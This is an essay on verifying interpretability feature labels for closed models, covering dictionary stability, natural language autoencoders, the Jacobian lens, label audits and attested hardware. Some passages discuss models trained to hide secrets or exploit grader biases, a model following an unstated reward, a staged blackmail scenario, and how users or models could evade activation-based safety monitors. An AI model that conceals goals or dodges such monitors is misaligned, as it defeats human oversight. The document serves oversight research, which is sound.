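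Stronger labelling models may help more, but if the experts in Kim's study were right that only 5% to 9% of features have a pattern that the labelling models missed, even a perfect labeller couldn't fix many of the failures. It could fix more if the experts had overlooked patterns themselves. One expert rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then changed his mind when he noticed that passages with phrases like "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. But he had read the labels before the passages, and the researchers think this may have biased him towards accepting them. Cammarata's much higher estimates for neurons also leave it unclear whether stronger tools find real patterns or accept looser ones.

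A rise in automated scores wouldn't prove that labels had improved, because changing the model used to score them can also raise the scores. Chen used different models to score the same labels, which GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The average score was 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev.

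## Whether findings on open models carry over to closed ones

Almost all of these failure rates come from open models, so anyone who applies them to Claude assumes that its features behave much like Gemma's or Llama's. Outsiders make the same assumption when they check a claim about Claude by repeating one of Anthropic's methods on an open model.

Suppose Anthropic reports that feature 1234 in Claude stands for secrecy, and an outsider uses the same method to find a secrecy feature in Gemma. Her result could bear on three claims:

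- The method finds features that people can label accurately.
- Secrecy has its own feature in more than one language model.
- Feature 1234 in Claude stands for secrecy.

She has direct evidence that the method works on Gemma and that Gemma has a secrecy feature, which makes both more likely to be true of Claude. She has almost no evidence about Claude's feature 1234, because she has never seen when it is active. Claude could have a secrecy feature under another number, and feature 1234 could stand for discretion.

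An outside researcher who finds a direction in Gemma cannot look for that same direction in Claude, because it is a combination of Gemma's neurons. To find the matching direction in Claude, she would have to run the same text through both models and compare their activations.

Repeating the method does give her a starting estimate. Suppose 80 out of 100 labels hold up when she tests them on Gemma. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that labels on Claude are equally good, and would otherwise expect only half of them to be right, her estimate for any one label on Claude is

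$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

But she gets the same 71% for every label, so she still can't tell the good ones from the bad.

### Similar spaces, different features

The evidence that features carry over between models is mixed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier studies. Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that the spaces spanned by dictionary features are similar across different language models. But Paulo and Belrose got substantially different features when they trained dictionaries on the same data from different random starting points.

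Both results can be true, because two dictionaries can cover the same space with different directions. In a plane, one dictionary might have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Each pair spans the whole plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other. If the first pair stands for secrecy and politeness, the turned pair stands for blends of the two, such as discretion. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in 2026, when the features that changed with the starting point mostly clustered in small spaces that did reappear. Those features also contributed little to rebuilding the activations.

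In their own October 2026 study, Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired every feature with one in the reference to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. For a strict match, a feature had to have the same partner in both pairings, with both cosine similarities above 0.7.

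| Dictionary design | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK dictionaries keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. Even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another team would find the same features.

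Paired features can also have different labels. In a pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one dictionary's label described medical topics, particularly cancer, while the other's described mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs. Ghosh and colleagues picked one example from each range, so these pairs don't show how often labels diverge.

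A developer could fairly object that 50 million tokens is very little. OpenAI used 40 billion for GPT-4, and the share of strict matches was still rising at 50 million. But the figures may also overstate how well the method works. In two of the three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 possible numbers, this would be very unlikely unless both training runs had started from the same random weights. A separate team with its own starting weights would probably find fewer matches.

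This instability also limits what an outsider can conclude when she fails to find a feature. If she finds no secrecy feature in Gemma, Anthropic's label may still be right, because another dictionary for Gemma might have contained that feature.

### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Some re-runs test a method on cases where researchers already know the answer. Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to show how features combine to produce a model's next word. The method uses cross-layer transcoders, which predict the output of a model's neurons at one layer and all later layers from a small number of features. Researchers then draw a graph of the features that contributed to a particular word.

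Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a replication of circuit tracing on GPT-2 small. The company wrote its own version of the graph algorithm and trained a transcoder with 589,824 features. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain neurons make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely.

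The re-run found relevant features. The most influential ones tended to be active just before larger numbers in a sequence, and one responded to a later date even in Roman numerals. But their effects differed from those of the known neurons. The top feature favoured years whose last two digits were above about 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714.

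Someone who saw only the text that activates the top feature might well label it "greater than", but its direct effect is closer to "large number". Goodfire doesn't know why the activating text and the effect differ, and suggests that measuring one feature in isolation may miss how it interacts with others. Goodfire also chose the clearest features by hand, from a graph for a single prompt. Even so, the re-run is decent evidence that circuit tracing finds parts of a real mechanism.

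Details can fail to carry over even between Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme with "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found signs of the same plan in Opus 4.6. When they replaced the activation at the line break with one for "mouse", Haiku consistently switched to "mouse", but Opus didn't change its rhyme. A different way of steering worked on Opus about half the time. Both models seem to plan the rhyme, but what happens at one layer of Haiku is a poor guide to the same step in Opus, and results from Gemma are presumably an even worse guide to it.

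### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder skips the labelling step and turns each activation directly into text. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer. The score for the round trip is

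$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2}{\text{mean of } |\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

This score doesn't measure whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. This stage typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use their meaning rather than a hidden code.

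The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. False claims about the text were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers established this by comparing the descriptions with the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what Claude was considering.

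The researchers' best support for such a claim came from training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English, and they later found such examples. Outsiders couldn't have made this check, because they don't have the training data.

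Anthropic released its training code and trained versions for several open models, and people can try them on Neuronpedia. On Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 high-end graphics processors raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71, which is in the same range as on Claude. But chat data had a 50% weight in the main stage of training for the open versions, while the text for the Claude versions was about 95% ordinary documents. So an error rate measured on an open version may be wrong for Claude even if the two models are similar.

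Outsiders may be unable to reproduce even the behaviour that developers report in a closed model. In one experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, turned the edit into a steering direction, and got more odd numbers. They report that the experiment appears not to replicate through the public API, because the behaviour depends on the exact sampling settings.

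### Whose knowledge the description contains

A model that describes activations may also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) tested how much of a description comes from that knowledge. It examined two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for a model with no special training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

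The first tests came from earlier work and included tasks such as naming a country's currency. LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama did just as well when it read the text. The tests therefore couldn't show that LIT had learned anything from the activations that wasn't in the text.

The researchers then taught Llama facts about invented people, such as where they came from and what they liked to eat. When a person's country matched what their name suggested, LIT identified it 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and to zero when they made up the names and the facts entirely. They also taught the made-up facts to the describing model but not to the model it was describing. LIT still gave the taught answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, although the activations it was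 reading couldn't have contained the facts.

This is strong evidence against trusting such descriptions without checking them, but it may not apply to natural language autoencoders. Unlike those autoencoders, LIT and Patchscopes don't have to produce text from which another model can rebuild the activation. The researchers also used only fairly small models.

The same doubt arises in one of Anthropic's audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that, like the one in Anthropic's planted-objective game, had learned its graders' biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study. The researchers had trained the verbalizer on generic text but built it from a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study. The name could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source may not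 matter to an auditor, since the altered model has learned about the study either way, but it matters to someone checking what a particular activation represents.

Researchers working on open models have found a cleaner test. They build the verbalizer from the original model and apply it to a copy later trained to keep a secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the copies hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it. Across 12 copies of four models, the verbalizer's descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models from three families. They described the difference between a copy's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most copies.

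The verbalizer couldn't have memorized these secrets, so the results are good evidence that the method conveys information from the activations. But the verbalizer might still have inferred the word from the hints. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare it with a model given only the hints, much as Karvonen and colleagues compared internal tools with the transcript alone.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a researcher called Anurin, who found that the released autoencoders largely summarise their input and rely heavily on made-up quotations from it. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though doing so lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from the main stage of training. For Gemma 3 27B, a loss of that size would leave a score between 0.51 and 0.64. Much of what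 the descriptions convey is therefore about the text both models read rather than how either model processes it. Outsiders could discover this because they had both the verbalizer and the reconstructor for several autoencoders, whereas for Claude they have only selected descriptions.

Outsiders can also retrain the method and test it on harder questions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies Anthropic's recipe to Qwen3-8B and includes a test on English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The test resembles the Russian case in Opus 4.6, except that the researchers know each writer's native language and can score the descriptions against it.

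### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither a dictionary nor a model to write labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes Claude more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } \frac{\partial\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{x}_{\ell,\,t}}$$

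Here $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer on the same or a later token. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first shifts the second, and the mean is over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its effect on the last layer. The model's output weights convert that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the description.

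The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when Claude was working out how many legs a spider has, the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. But the method describes an activation only in single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variance in any layer, according to a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache.

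The lens should be much easier to reproduce than a dictionary. It is an average and doesn't start from random weights, so two teams that apply it to the same model and similar text should get nearly the same matrix. In a study of looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times, researchers ran the original fitting code on two looped models and an ordinary Qwen model. By the end of the fitting, the average for one Qwen layer was changing by only about 0.5%.

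The same study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), also shows how a method can fail on a different architecture. The researchers first treated each looped model as one long ordinary model, and the lens gave no useful readings on either one. After they changed where in the computation the lens measures effects, steering along its directions changed the models' answers as predicted. They could find and fix the problem because they could inspect the models. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture, so an outsider can't tell whether a lens that works on Qwen would need similar changes for Claude.

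Other people have also tried the lens on open models. Neuronpedia hosts readings for some of them, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example. Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to comment on the work. His contribution to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes what the company describes as an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This is better evidence for the method than another experiment by Anthropic would be, but it can't confirm a particular reading on Claude, such as the words "fake" and "fictional" that the lens produced while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario.

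The emotion directions in Sonnet 4.5 are also well suited to a re-run, because anyone can follow the published procedure on an open model such as Gemma. If steering along the resulting directions changed that model's behaviour in similar ways, emotion directions would seem more likely to be a general property of language models. The re-run should also include the static word vectors that earlier critics used, to show how much of the result is due to the wording of the stories. But even a perfect match in Gemma would not show whether Anthropic's "desperate" direction in Sonnet 4.5 is labelled correctly.

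### Models explain themselves better

An outside labeller who got access to Claude's activations might still face another handicap. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first posted in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a feature's direction, not examples of text, and learned from the labels on Neuronpedia. They then tested each model on features it hadn't seen and on whole activations.

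| Explainer | Similarity to existing feature labels (0–100) | Prediction of whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the same model) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial mapping | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained mapping | 74 | 34 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

The much larger Llama 70B was worse at explaining the 8B model than the 8B model itself was. Part of the reason is that the two models' activations differ in size, so the researchers had to learn a mapping between them. Training this mapping beforehand closed most of the gap for features but much less of it for whole activations. Models were also better at predicting the effects of interventions on themselves. When the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations, Qwen predicted the outcome exactly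 in 64% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 54%.

The first column of scores warrants some caution because it measures agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, and many automated labels are wrong. The advantage was larger in the second column, which doesn't depend on such labels for the activations being tested. The gap was even bigger for LIT in the other Li study. Ministral averaged only 8% on the simple factual questions when it read Llama's activations, while Llama averaged about 60% when it read them.

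This handicap affects methods that read activations directly, including natural language autoencoders, but not labels written from activating passages. An outsider could write those labels for Claude with any good model if Anthropic supplied the passages and activation strengths. For methods that read activations directly, evaluators inside Anthropic would probably do best with a copy of Claude or a close relative. An older Claude might be good enough, since an explainer built from Llama 3 did as well on Llama 3.1 as one built from Llama 3.1 itself. But Anthropic would have to supply the older model too, and the evaluators would then depend on one Claude model to describe another.

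## What disclosure would make a published label checkable

Anthropic could also let anyone check its labels, not just a few evaluators, without releasing its current models. The table lists possible disclosures from least to most extensive, with the claims about precision, recall and steering that each would let outsiders test.

| Disclosure | Claims outsiders can test | What they still take on trust | Cost to the developer |
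|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, activity threshold, labelling prompt, method of choosing features | None, but readers learn what the developer tested | That the developer followed this method | A few hours of writing |
| Random examples at every strength, with counts, plus text where the feature is silent | Precision, and recall roughly | That the examples are random and the strengths real | Low, if the text isn't private |
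| Strength of every active feature on a public corpus | Precision and recall on that corpus | That the strengths come from the stated model | Some computing, and a lot of data about the model's internals |
| A service that returns feature strengths for outsiders' own text | Precision and recall on any text | The same | Servers, staff, some risk of copying |
| The same service with steered outputs | All three | Also that the developer changed only the stated feature | The same, plus some harmful outputs |
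| Weights and dictionary of a retired model | All three, for that model | That the developer's published labels describe these weights | Permanent loss of secrecy |

van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for automated label scores. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, asks developers to give evaluators access to activations and steering. The other disclosures in the table, and the audit of randomly drawn labels described below, are based on what each test requires, not on a published proposal.

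### From a page of methods to the weights

A page of methods is the easiest thing for a developer to disclose because the developer already has the facts. The checklist covers the text collection, the number of activating examples and how the researchers picked them, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability. To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several random draws. They advise caution if reliability is below 0.5, or if the top features on two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

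For a closed model, it would also be useful to disclose which model judged the labels and how many features the researchers tried and dropped. A label that passed when 39 others failed deserves more suspicion than one that passed when no others were tried. These disclosures would show outsiders how far to trust the developer's own test, though they wouldn't let outsiders test a label themselves.

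The next thing to disclose is examples from across the activation range. Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet has everything needed to check precision except the counts. Checking recall also requires text on which the feature is inactive, and sampling such text at random finds misses slowly. If a concept occurs on 1 token in 10,000, then 1,000 such passages of 128 tokens would contain it only about 13 times. A developer would do better to search for the concept by keyword, then publish the total number of hits and the number on which the feature was inactive. If the bridge feature were inactive on 60 of 500 mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, its recall would be 88% on text that names the bridge.

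If a developer published the strength of every active feature on each token of a public corpus, outsiders could do the counting themselves. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active per token. At five bytes for each feature's ID and strength, 10 million tokens would take up at most about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Outsiders could also write rival labels and see which other features are active where the labelled one is inactive. This might reveal a "fraud" feature that has absorbed part of "deception". But the developer would know the text in advance and could adjust its labels to fit. The corpus might also lack the text needed to tell two labels apart, such as a peach jam recipe to separate "watermelon" from "summer fruit".

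A service that accepted outsiders' own text would solve both problems. Steering could come later because, unlike reading feature strengths, the ability to turn any feature up or down might let someone get the model to write things that its training normally prevents. A developer would therefore probably limit steering to vetted researchers or to harmless features.

Releasing a retired model's weights would let outsiders test that model's labels directly. If Anthropic published Claude 3 Sonnet's weights with the three dictionaries from 2024, anyone could test the bridge, code-error and secrecy labels. The results would show how often Anthropic's published labels had been right, which is better evidence about its standards than a test on Gemma, though they wouldn't validate a label on Mythos 5.2. But a developer can't take weights back after releasing them, and competitors would learn from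 them how it built its models.

### Why a dictionary needs its model

If a developer published only the dictionary, outsiders could do little with it. A feature's strength depends on $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i$, and they would have the weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the bias $a_i$ but not the activation $\mathbf{x}$.

Nor do the weights mean anything by themselves. Suppose a feature's weights are (0.6, 0.8), its bias is zero, and the activation on some token is (3, 4), which gives a strength of 5. Turn both by 90 degrees and they become (−0.8, 0.6) and (−4, 3), but the strength is still 5. In general,

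$$(R\mathbf{e}_i) \cdot (R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

for any rotation $R$. So the same list of weights could belong to a "secrecy" feature in one model and a "watermelon" feature in another, and only the activations would show which.

Outsiders could still compare features with one another, and might suspect that "deception" and "fraud" overlap if their directions were similar. But they still couldn't test any of the three claims, and the developer would have revealed the model's width.

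Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, show how much interpreting a model depends on connecting its numbers to text. They trained a copy of GPT-2 small on a secretly shuffled vocabulary. The model could still predict who receives the bag in "John gave the bag to", but standard methods for tracing how it reached the answer gave results too noisy to follow. They shuffled the vocabulary to hide users' prompts, and they had access to the whole model, so someone with only a dictionary would have much less to work with.

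### An audit of 59 labels

If a developer runs a query service and says its labels are good, outsiders can test that claim with a fairly small random sample, provided the developer can't change the labels after learning which ones they will test.

The developer therefore starts by publishing a cryptographic hash of its model, dictionary, labels and thresholds. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. It takes almost no effort to publish, and nobody can feasibly work out an unknown dictionary from it or make a different file with the same hash.

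The developer can also build the fingerprint as a tree. It hashes each feature's entry, then each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. It can then prove that one label belongs to the published set by revealing only that entry and one hash for each level of the tree. For 34 million features that means 26 hashes, because a tree with 25 levels holds at most $2^{25}$ entries, slightly fewer than 34 million.

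The audit would go like this:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint, and both sides agree on a standard, such as at least 80% precision and 80% recall.
2. Outsiders draw feature numbers at random from a source that neither side controls, such as a later public lottery.
3. The developer reveals those labels, and outsiders test them on their own text through the service.
4. Any label that the developer refuses to reveal counts as a failure.

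If 5% of all the labels would fail, the chance that 59 random ones all pass is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

and it is lower still if more than 5% would fail. So if 59 pass and none fails, outsiders can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the labels would fail the same test. If they are willing to allow one failure, they need 93 labels for the same conclusion.

This audit is hard to pass, because even a developer whose true failure rate was 2% would get through 59 labels without a failure only about 30% of the time. If half the labels were bad, as in Kim and colleagues' study, ten labels in a row would pass only about once in a thousand tries. The audit therefore suits a list of labels that the developer has checked by hand and relies on in its system cards. For a whole dictionary, outsiders should estimate the failure rate instead of requiring zero failures.

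Testing each label takes more passages than a reader might expect. To estimate a precision near 90% to within five points, with 95% confidence, an outsider needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138.3$$

or 139 activations. Her random draws should come from different passages, because neighbouring tokens tend to stand or fall together. If precision might be near 50%, she needs 385. For a feature active on 1 token in 100,000, finding 139 activations takes about 14 million tokens of text, though one run of that text can serve all 59 features.

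Estimating recall near 90% takes another 139 passages, chosen because they contain the concept. This brings the audit to 59 × 278 = 16,402 passages. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 273 hours, or seven full-time weeks.

The result would cover only precision and recall, and its accuracy would depend on how well the judges recognise the concept. If they count too much as "deception", all 59 labels could pass despite being too broad.

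### A service that already exists for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States shows that a remote service can work. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and researchers can use it free of charge. The models listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama-3.1-405B, which few university groups could run themselves because its weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

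*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service works. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. The NNsight software turns the program into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs the graph on its own copy of the model and returns the results. Because the experiment is separate from the model, many researchers can share one copy.

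A second team has reused the design. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service that accepts the same kind of program, runs on workstation graphics cards and handles requests in the order they arrive.

A service for Claude would need much tighter limits than NDIF, which can let users read and edit almost anything because its models are open. Anthropic would want to accept only a few kinds of request, such as the strength of feature 1234 on a given passage, or a continuation of the passage with that feature set to a given value. These requests would be too limited for most interpretability research but enough to check a label.

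### Making sure the numbers come from the stated model

A dishonest developer could fake the answers from such a service. It could ask an ordinary language model whether each passage is about deception and return a high strength whenever the reply was yes. The "deception" label would then pass every test of precision and recall, even if Claude had no such feature. A fingerprint wouldn't help, because it shows that the files haven't changed but not that the developer used them to produce the numbers.

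Attested hardware is the more practical remedy. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter through software. The processor computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider compares the signed fingerprint with the one the developer published. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the manufacturer.

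Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for running safety benchmarks. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data, so neither side sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links fingerprints of the model, code and data to the result. The signed statement goes into a public log. The same kind of hardware can then prove to users that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

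The test code could run the dictionary on outsiders' passages and count how many labels passed. The passages would stay hidden from the developer, so it couldn't tune its labels to fit them.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on CPUs at under two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues noted that confidential computing didn't yet support several graphics processors working together.

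Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a 229-billion-parameter model on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell processors and compared its speed with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software with poor settings lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they describe the paired tests in detail. They didn't measure models spread over several servers or the time that attestation takes, and they assumed the protection was secure.

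That security depends on who has physical access to the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with such access can forge the server's attestation, an attack that Intel and AMD regard as out of scope. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia doesn't claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users must also trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. If a developer runs its own data centre, outsiders would be trusting the company they want to check. Machines in someone else's data centre would give them better evidence.

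Zero-knowledge proofs do not rely on the hardware. The developer commits to its weights and then proves mathematically that those weights produced a given result, without revealing them. The proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Another system took 986 seconds for a commitment and 803 for the proof on each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

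Those figures rule out proofs for ordinary chat, where the model needs a new pass for every token it generates. Proofs for a label check are closer to practical, because the model only has to process existing text, and one pass can cover a whole passage. At 1,789 seconds per passage, proofs for the audit's 16,402 passages would take about 340 days on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Outsiders could cut this by asking for proofs of a random sample. The developer would commit to all 16,402 answers, and the outsiders would then pick 59 for the developer to prove. Those proofs would take about 29 hours. If they are all valid, the outsiders can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers are false. Up to about 820 answers could still be false, enough for nearly three bad labels to pass if the developer concentrated the false answers on them.

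The developer needs to prove the computation only up to the layer that the dictionary reads. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so a proof for a middle-layer feature could stop about halfway through the model. Wang's example is GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can handle DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, while the proof's size and checking time stay constant. The constant size and checking time mostly help the outsider, since the developer still has to produce the proof.

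*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that requires less computation. The developer commits to every activation in a run, using a tree of hashes. The checker picks a random output and follows a random path back to the input, checking at each step that the committed activations and the true weights give the stated value. This takes milliseconds, and in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B it detected when a model that behaved very differently had been substituted.

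The method isn't ready for feature labels. Each check reveals some of the model's weights and activations, which a closed developer wouldn't accept. Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models typically appeared only in the late layers, while the published Claude features come from earlier layers. Someone would have to adapt the check to start from a feature instead of an output, then test whether it still detects cheating.

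### Four objections from developers

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people with access to a model's activations and gradients might recover parts of the model, possibly even its weights. They think structured access through an API can reduce this risk.

A label check also needs far less than full activations. If the service reports only whether a feature is off or in one of ten bands of strength, it reveals about 3.5 bits per token. Reading one feature on each of 16,402 passages of 128 tokens would reveal roughly 0.9 megabytes. Searching for the activations would add to that total, and a small total doesn't prove that copying is impossible, but ordinary chat already gives competitors far more to learn from. Copying is a stronger objection to releasing the 15 gigabytes of public-corpus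 data, which would show how hundreds of features respond to every token. A developer worried about copying might therefore prefer a limited service to a bulk release, even though the service lets outsiders test more.

Private text is easier to deal with. A developer may be unable to publish examples from users' conversations or licensed data, but it can use a public corpus instead, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4 viewer that Willison described. If the developer offers a query service, outsiders can supply their own text, though they would need public chat collections or invented dialogues to test features about conversations.

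Developers have a better case against disclosure when they use a feature for monitoring. If users could see the strength of the "security bypass" feature, they could reword a request until it fell below the alarm threshold. A model might also learn to avoid activating known features if its training data described them or its training penalised whatever set off the alarm. Apollo Research argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than visible behaviour, but doesn't measure the difference.

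The developer can include its monitoring features in the fingerprint without naming them. Outsiders would test a random sample, and the developer would stop using the sampled features as alarms. Losing 59 features might be bearable if the developer has several hundred, but not if it has only 80. In that case, the test could run on attested hardware that releases only the number of labels that passed, so outsiders would learn the failure rate without attackers learning which features to avoid. However, because outsiders wouldn't see the labels, the test code would need a language model to write the test passages, and nobody could question its choices afterwards.

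The last objection is cost. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards for outside access take up staff time, and that the people who could build them may be busy. They suggest a dedicated contact person and shared standards, so that each arrangement doesn't have to be negotiated from scratch. For labels, computing is probably a minor expense, because 14 million tokens is very little text for a company that serves millions of users. Most of the cost would come from building a secure service and answering researchers' questions. That expense seems reasonable for labels that support a release decision, but hard to justify for labels that only illustrate a research paper. Publishing a page of methods and a fingerprint would cost very little in either case.

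### What laws and codes require

No current law or code appears to require developers to test their feature labels or let the public check them. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models. Charnock and colleagues say the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. It may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative.

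They propose an access level for each of these standards. They think prompts and replies with minimal information can count as best practice. Limited access to internals, which can include activations, corresponds to the state of the art, and full access corresponds to the more innovative standard. They expect that the standards may change, but under this proposal a developer could meet the lowest standard without showing anyone an activation.

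Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should normally get whatever access a company's own tests relied on, including steering where the company used it. It says the Code already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for the company's own evaluators. It also says that models that recognise tests could undermine the assurance that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 US defence authorisation act are meant to provide. But it doesn't identify a duty in any of these laws to disclose activations or publish error rates for labels.

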